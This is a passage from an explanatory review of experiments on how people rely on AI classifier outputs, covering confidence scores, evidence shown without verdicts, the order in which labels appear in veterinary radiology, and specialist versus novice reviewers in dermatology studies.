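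It is more surprising that the score didn't help, because every score in this analysis was low and should have made people doubt the verdict. When Bondi and colleagues told people that their model was unsure about a wildlife photograph, the share of its wrong answers that people accepted fell by about nine percentage points. A low percentage may be a weaker warning than a plain notice, or a page of argument may outweigh it. People in this part of the study also judged only sentences with scores of 75% or lower, so a low score gave them little reason to be more careful with one sentence than with the last.

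We can't tell from these sentences how a high score affects people. A wrong verdict marked "high (95%)" might well persuade people who would reject the same verdict without a number. In the noisy-photograph experiment by Tejeda Lemus and colleagues, showing confidence made people switch answers more often with the weakest classifier and less often with the strongest.

### Evidence without a verdict

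The group that saw only search results and quotations judged 73.3% of the low-scored sentences correctly, the highest share of any group, compared with 67.3% for people working alone (p = 0.023). The evidence helped when the AI's verdict, which this group did not see, was right, and it did no detectable harm when the verdict was wrong. Searching and judging are separate steps, so the assistant could find useful quotations and still draw the wrong conclusion from them.

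The benefit disappeared with practice. In a later round with the same pool of people, those working alone averaged 82.7% on the full set of 1,918 sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. Seeing the evidence no longer made a significant difference on the low-scored sentences, and seeing the full output, with verdict and score, made people less accurate than they were alone (p = 0.004).

Jain and colleagues also tried routing the sentences with low scores to people. The AI alone was right about 87.7% of all the sentences. Accuracy rose to 89.3% when the majority answer from people working without help replaced the AI's answer on the 280 low-scoring sentences, and to 91.3% when people had the evidence. Some of the gain with evidence may come from practice, since people from the earlier rounds could take part again. The researchers also picked the 62% threshold using the same sentences on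 which they measured the results, which tends to make a method look better than it is.

A photograph has no obvious equivalent of a quotation. Software could show pictures of real foxes beside the image under review, or pictures of the animals most often confused with foxes, and leave the reviewer to compare them. Such pictures would still reveal the classifier's label, whereas a quotation may support either verdict.

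### Hiding the label until the reviewer has looked

Software could also hold the label back until the reviewer has formed an opinion. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs and marked each of 33 possible findings as present or absent. The AI gave every finding a confidence score and put a red flag on those scoring 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw this output from the start, and eight saw it only after recording their own answers, which they could then change.

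Both groups eventually saw the flags and the scores, so the experiment varied only the order.

| | AI output at once | Own reading first |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that matched the AI's | 91% | 89% |
| Flagged findings marked as present | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy, all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy on clearer findings when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy on clearer findings when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
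| Median time per X-ray | 152 seconds | 139 seconds |

The overall percentages look close because most findings were absent from most X-rays. Someone who marked every finding as absent would have matched the AI 89% of the time and been right 93% of the time, which is better than either group of radiologists. The difference between the groups is clearer on the findings the AI flagged. Radiologists who saw the flags immediately followed them six percentage points more often than the other group, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

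Reading the images before seeing the AI's answers seemed to protect radiologists from its mistakes, but they also made less use of its correct answers. They revised only 70 of the 10,560 answers they had recorded, and kept about 95% of those that conflicted with the AI's, although the AI was more accurate than they were.

The researchers were surprised to find no sign that reading the X-ray first took longer. But there were only 19 readers, and their times ranged from about one minute per X-ray to more than six. Judging by the published standard errors, reading first could have added more than a minute to the median time or saved even more.

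### Separating the flag from the score

The 60% threshold gives another way to tell the two influences apart. The AI rates findings with scores of 59% and 61% as almost equally likely to be present, but flags only the second. If radiologists responded only to the score, they should treat the two nearly alike.

| | AI output at once | Own reading first |
|---|---|---|
| Marked as present, scores of 55% to 59% (no flag) | 20% | 25% |
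| Marked as present, scores of 60% to 65% (flag) | 48% | 40% |
| Difference | 28 points | 15 points |

The flag didn't cause all of the 28-point jump. Radiologists who read the X-rays before seeing the flags had a 15-point jump, and they rarely changed an answer afterwards, so most of their jump must have come from the X-rays themselves. The findings just above the threshold may have been easier to see. Subtracting the 15 points leaves about 13 as a rough estimate of the flag's effect, and Fogliato and colleagues' regression on all the scores gives the same difference.

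The model's yes-or-no label still influenced these specialists even though they could see the score. The estimate rests on two small groups and on the findings that happened to fall near the threshold, but the difference in the regression was statistically significant (p < 0.01). It suggests that designers worried about over-reliance should think about the label before the score. A reviewer who sees "60%" with a red flag may reach a different decision from one who sees "59%" without it, although they have almost the same information.

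Early flags didn't seem to make the radiologists careless about the rest of the X-ray, the kind of complacency Harris and colleagues suspected in their experiment with coloured borders. Radiologists who saw the flags at once marked 7% of the unflagged findings as present, while those who read the X-ray first marked 8%, a difference that could easily be chance.

The effect of the order also depended on how urgent the finding was. For findings that need immediate care, radiologists marked 67% of the flagged ones as present when they saw the flags from the start and 65% when they read the image first. For less urgent findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues think the radiologists may have put more effort into the urgent findings. The team chose this comparison after seeing the main results, so it needs to be tested in a new study.

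The radiologists had to examine every X-ray in detail anyway. In bulk label checking, examining each image before seeing the model's answer would use up most of the time a classifier saves, so it makes more sense for a small queue of doubtful images than for the whole dataset.

### Do wary or well-paid reviewers resist better?

The emissions-table experiment by Beck and colleagues had 2,784 participants, many more than the others. Every participant saw a value that an AI had supposedly extracted, and none saw a confidence score, so the experiment can't measure the effect of showing either one. It does show what makes people more or less likely to catch a wrong suggestion.

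The first three of the ten values were all correct for some participants and all wrong for others, but both groups did equally well on the remaining seven. Participants may have judged each value afresh, or many of them may not have noticed the early errors and so had no reason to become more careful.

Paying for accuracy made no difference either. Half of the participants could earn an extra 75 pence, on top of a payment of £1.95, if they were among the most accurate 10%. This bonus was small and most people could not win it, but Jain and colleagues doubled people's pay if they got at least 80% of their answers right, and that didn't reduce over-reliance on the AI's verdicts either. Offering people more money to be right won't help much if they accept wrong answers because they find them convincing.

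Attitudes to AI did seem to matter. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about AI and automation. Those with less favourable views caught more of the wrong values and were more accurate overall, even after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task. More than half of the sample hadn't taken the survey, and they performed much like those who viewed AI more favourably.

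These results don't justify hiring sceptics. Sceptics also rejected more correct values, so at least part of their advantage came from a greater readiness to reject. That readiness helped because four of the seven values that counted were wrong. With a classifier that is usually right, it could lower final label accuracy. The researchers also couldn't assign attitudes at random, and people who distrust AI may differ in other ways that make them better at reading tables.

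The type of error affected how often people caught it more than anything about the participants did. People caught 82% of misspelt or invented numbers and about 77% of numbers taken from the wrong row or column, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the accounting rules. Much of this drop is probably due to ignorance of the rules rather than deference to the suggestions, but the experiment can't show how much because it had no group that worked without suggestions.

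Beck and colleagues found that people flag fewer values when they have to type a replacement. They recommend having different people flag errors and correct them, so that the reviewer who decides whether a label is wrong doesn't save work by accepting it. This would be easy to arrange for images, and it would work with or without confidence scores.

### Specialists and novices

Just as a novice may not know accounting rules, a novice in medicine may not know what a melanoma looks like. *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, 2020) is the largest comparison of specialists and novices. Its 302 participants, from 41 countries, included 169 qualified dermatologists, 77 trainees and 38 general practitioners. They sorted pictures of skin lesions into seven diagnoses, first alone and then with one of four aids.

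| Aid | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| The classifier's probability for each of the seven diagnoses | Rose from 63.6% to 77.0% |
| The classifier's probability that the lesion was malignant | No improvement |
| Similar pictures with known diagnoses | No improvement |
| How often other people had chosen each diagnosis | Improved |

No group in the experiment saw the classifier's first diagnosis without probabilities, so the 13-point gain may be due to the label alone. The second aid, by contrast, gave people the chance of malignancy without naming any of the seven diagnoses. A high chance of malignancy doesn't tell a doctor which of three kinds of malignant lesion is in the picture, but the researchers point out that it might help with a yes-or-no decision about a biopsy.

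The third aid, similar pictures, probably comes closest in these experiments to showing people evidence without the model's answer. It didn't succeed the way quotations did with the fact-checkers. People spent an average of 16.5 seconds with the similar pictures, compared with 4.6 seconds with the seven probabilities, and they looked at fewer of the pictures as the task went on. Tschandl and colleagues note that other ways of presenting similar pictures might work better.

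Novices relied on the probabilities more than specialists did. People with under a year of practice changed 26.0% of their diagnoses after seeing them, while those with more than ten years changed 14.7%. The most experienced gained nothing from the AI when they had been sure of their own answer, and about 13 points when they hadn't. The researchers judged sureness by how quickly people answered, which is only a rough guide. When the classifier gave a different diagnosis, these experts changed theirs 30% of the time if they had been sure and 54% if they hadn't. There were only 15 of them, so both percentages could be off by more than 15 points.

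### Do specialists resist wrong advice?

Changing fewer answers helps only when the advice is bad. To test this, Tschandl and colleagues corrupted the classifier's output for 155 of the participants. Where the classifier had favoured the correct diagnosis, they swapped the probabilities so that a random wrong diagnosis ranked highest. The median participant's accuracy rose by 9.5 points with the genuine output and fell by 6.3 points with the corrupted output.

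Participants gave their own diagnosis first, so a net loss means they abandoned correct answers, which is over-reliance in the strict sense. This happened at every level of experience, including among the 14 people with more than ten years of practice. That group is too small to show whether they resisted better than the trainees.

The swapped output had both a wrong label and a wrong score, so this experiment can't separate their effects either. It was close to the worst case for a reviewer, because it attached high probabilities to wrong diagnoses. In one respect, though, the task was easier than real review, because a randomly picked diagnosis will often look absurd to a specialist, while a real classifier tends to make plausible mistakes.

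When participants disagreed with the classifier, they were also more likely to adopt its diagnosis if it gave that diagnosis a much higher probability than theirs. They rarely switched to anything but its first choice. This fits the idea that people use the scores, but it compares different images shown with the same display. When the classifier strongly disagrees with a doctor about a lesion, the doctor's mistake may also be easier to see on a second look.

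Specialists may resist AI errors better than novices because they see more in the image, even if they are no more suspicious of AI. Suppose a novice and a specialist both trust a score of 95% on a wrong label, which implies odds of 19 to 1 that the label is right. If the novice finds visual evidence of 3 to 1 against the label, the odds are still about 6 to 1 in its favour, and the novice keeps it. If the specialist notices a detail that makes the evidence 30 to 1 against, the odds fall to 0.63 to 1, or about a 39% chance that the label is right, and the specialist rejects it.

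If that account is right, expertise should protect reviewers when they can see something the classifier missed, but not when the image is ambiguous. The dermatologists' results fit this, since the experts who were unsure changed their answers most often. The error types in the emissions tables also fit, since people caught the mistakes they knew how to recognise.

A newer classifier produced a similar pattern of gains. *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* describes PanDerm, a large model for skin images, and a test in which 41 clinicians sorted lesions into seven classes with and without its probabilities. Their accuracy rose from 69% to 80% with PanDerm's help. The improvement was 17% for the least competent clinicians, 12% for the middle group and 6% for the most competent. As in the older study, clinicians saw labels and probabilities together, so the result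 doesn't show the effect of the probabilities alone.

The smaller gains among specialists could reflect resistance to the model, but specialists also had fewer errors to correct. PanDerm alone was right 81% of the time, about as often as the clinicians who used it. Clinicians using PanDerm evidently still overruled it, but to end up with about the same accuracy, they must have rejected roughly as many of its correct answers as they fixed wrong ones. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists’ Accuracy* reports that dermatologists with AI support were less accurate than the algorithm alone.
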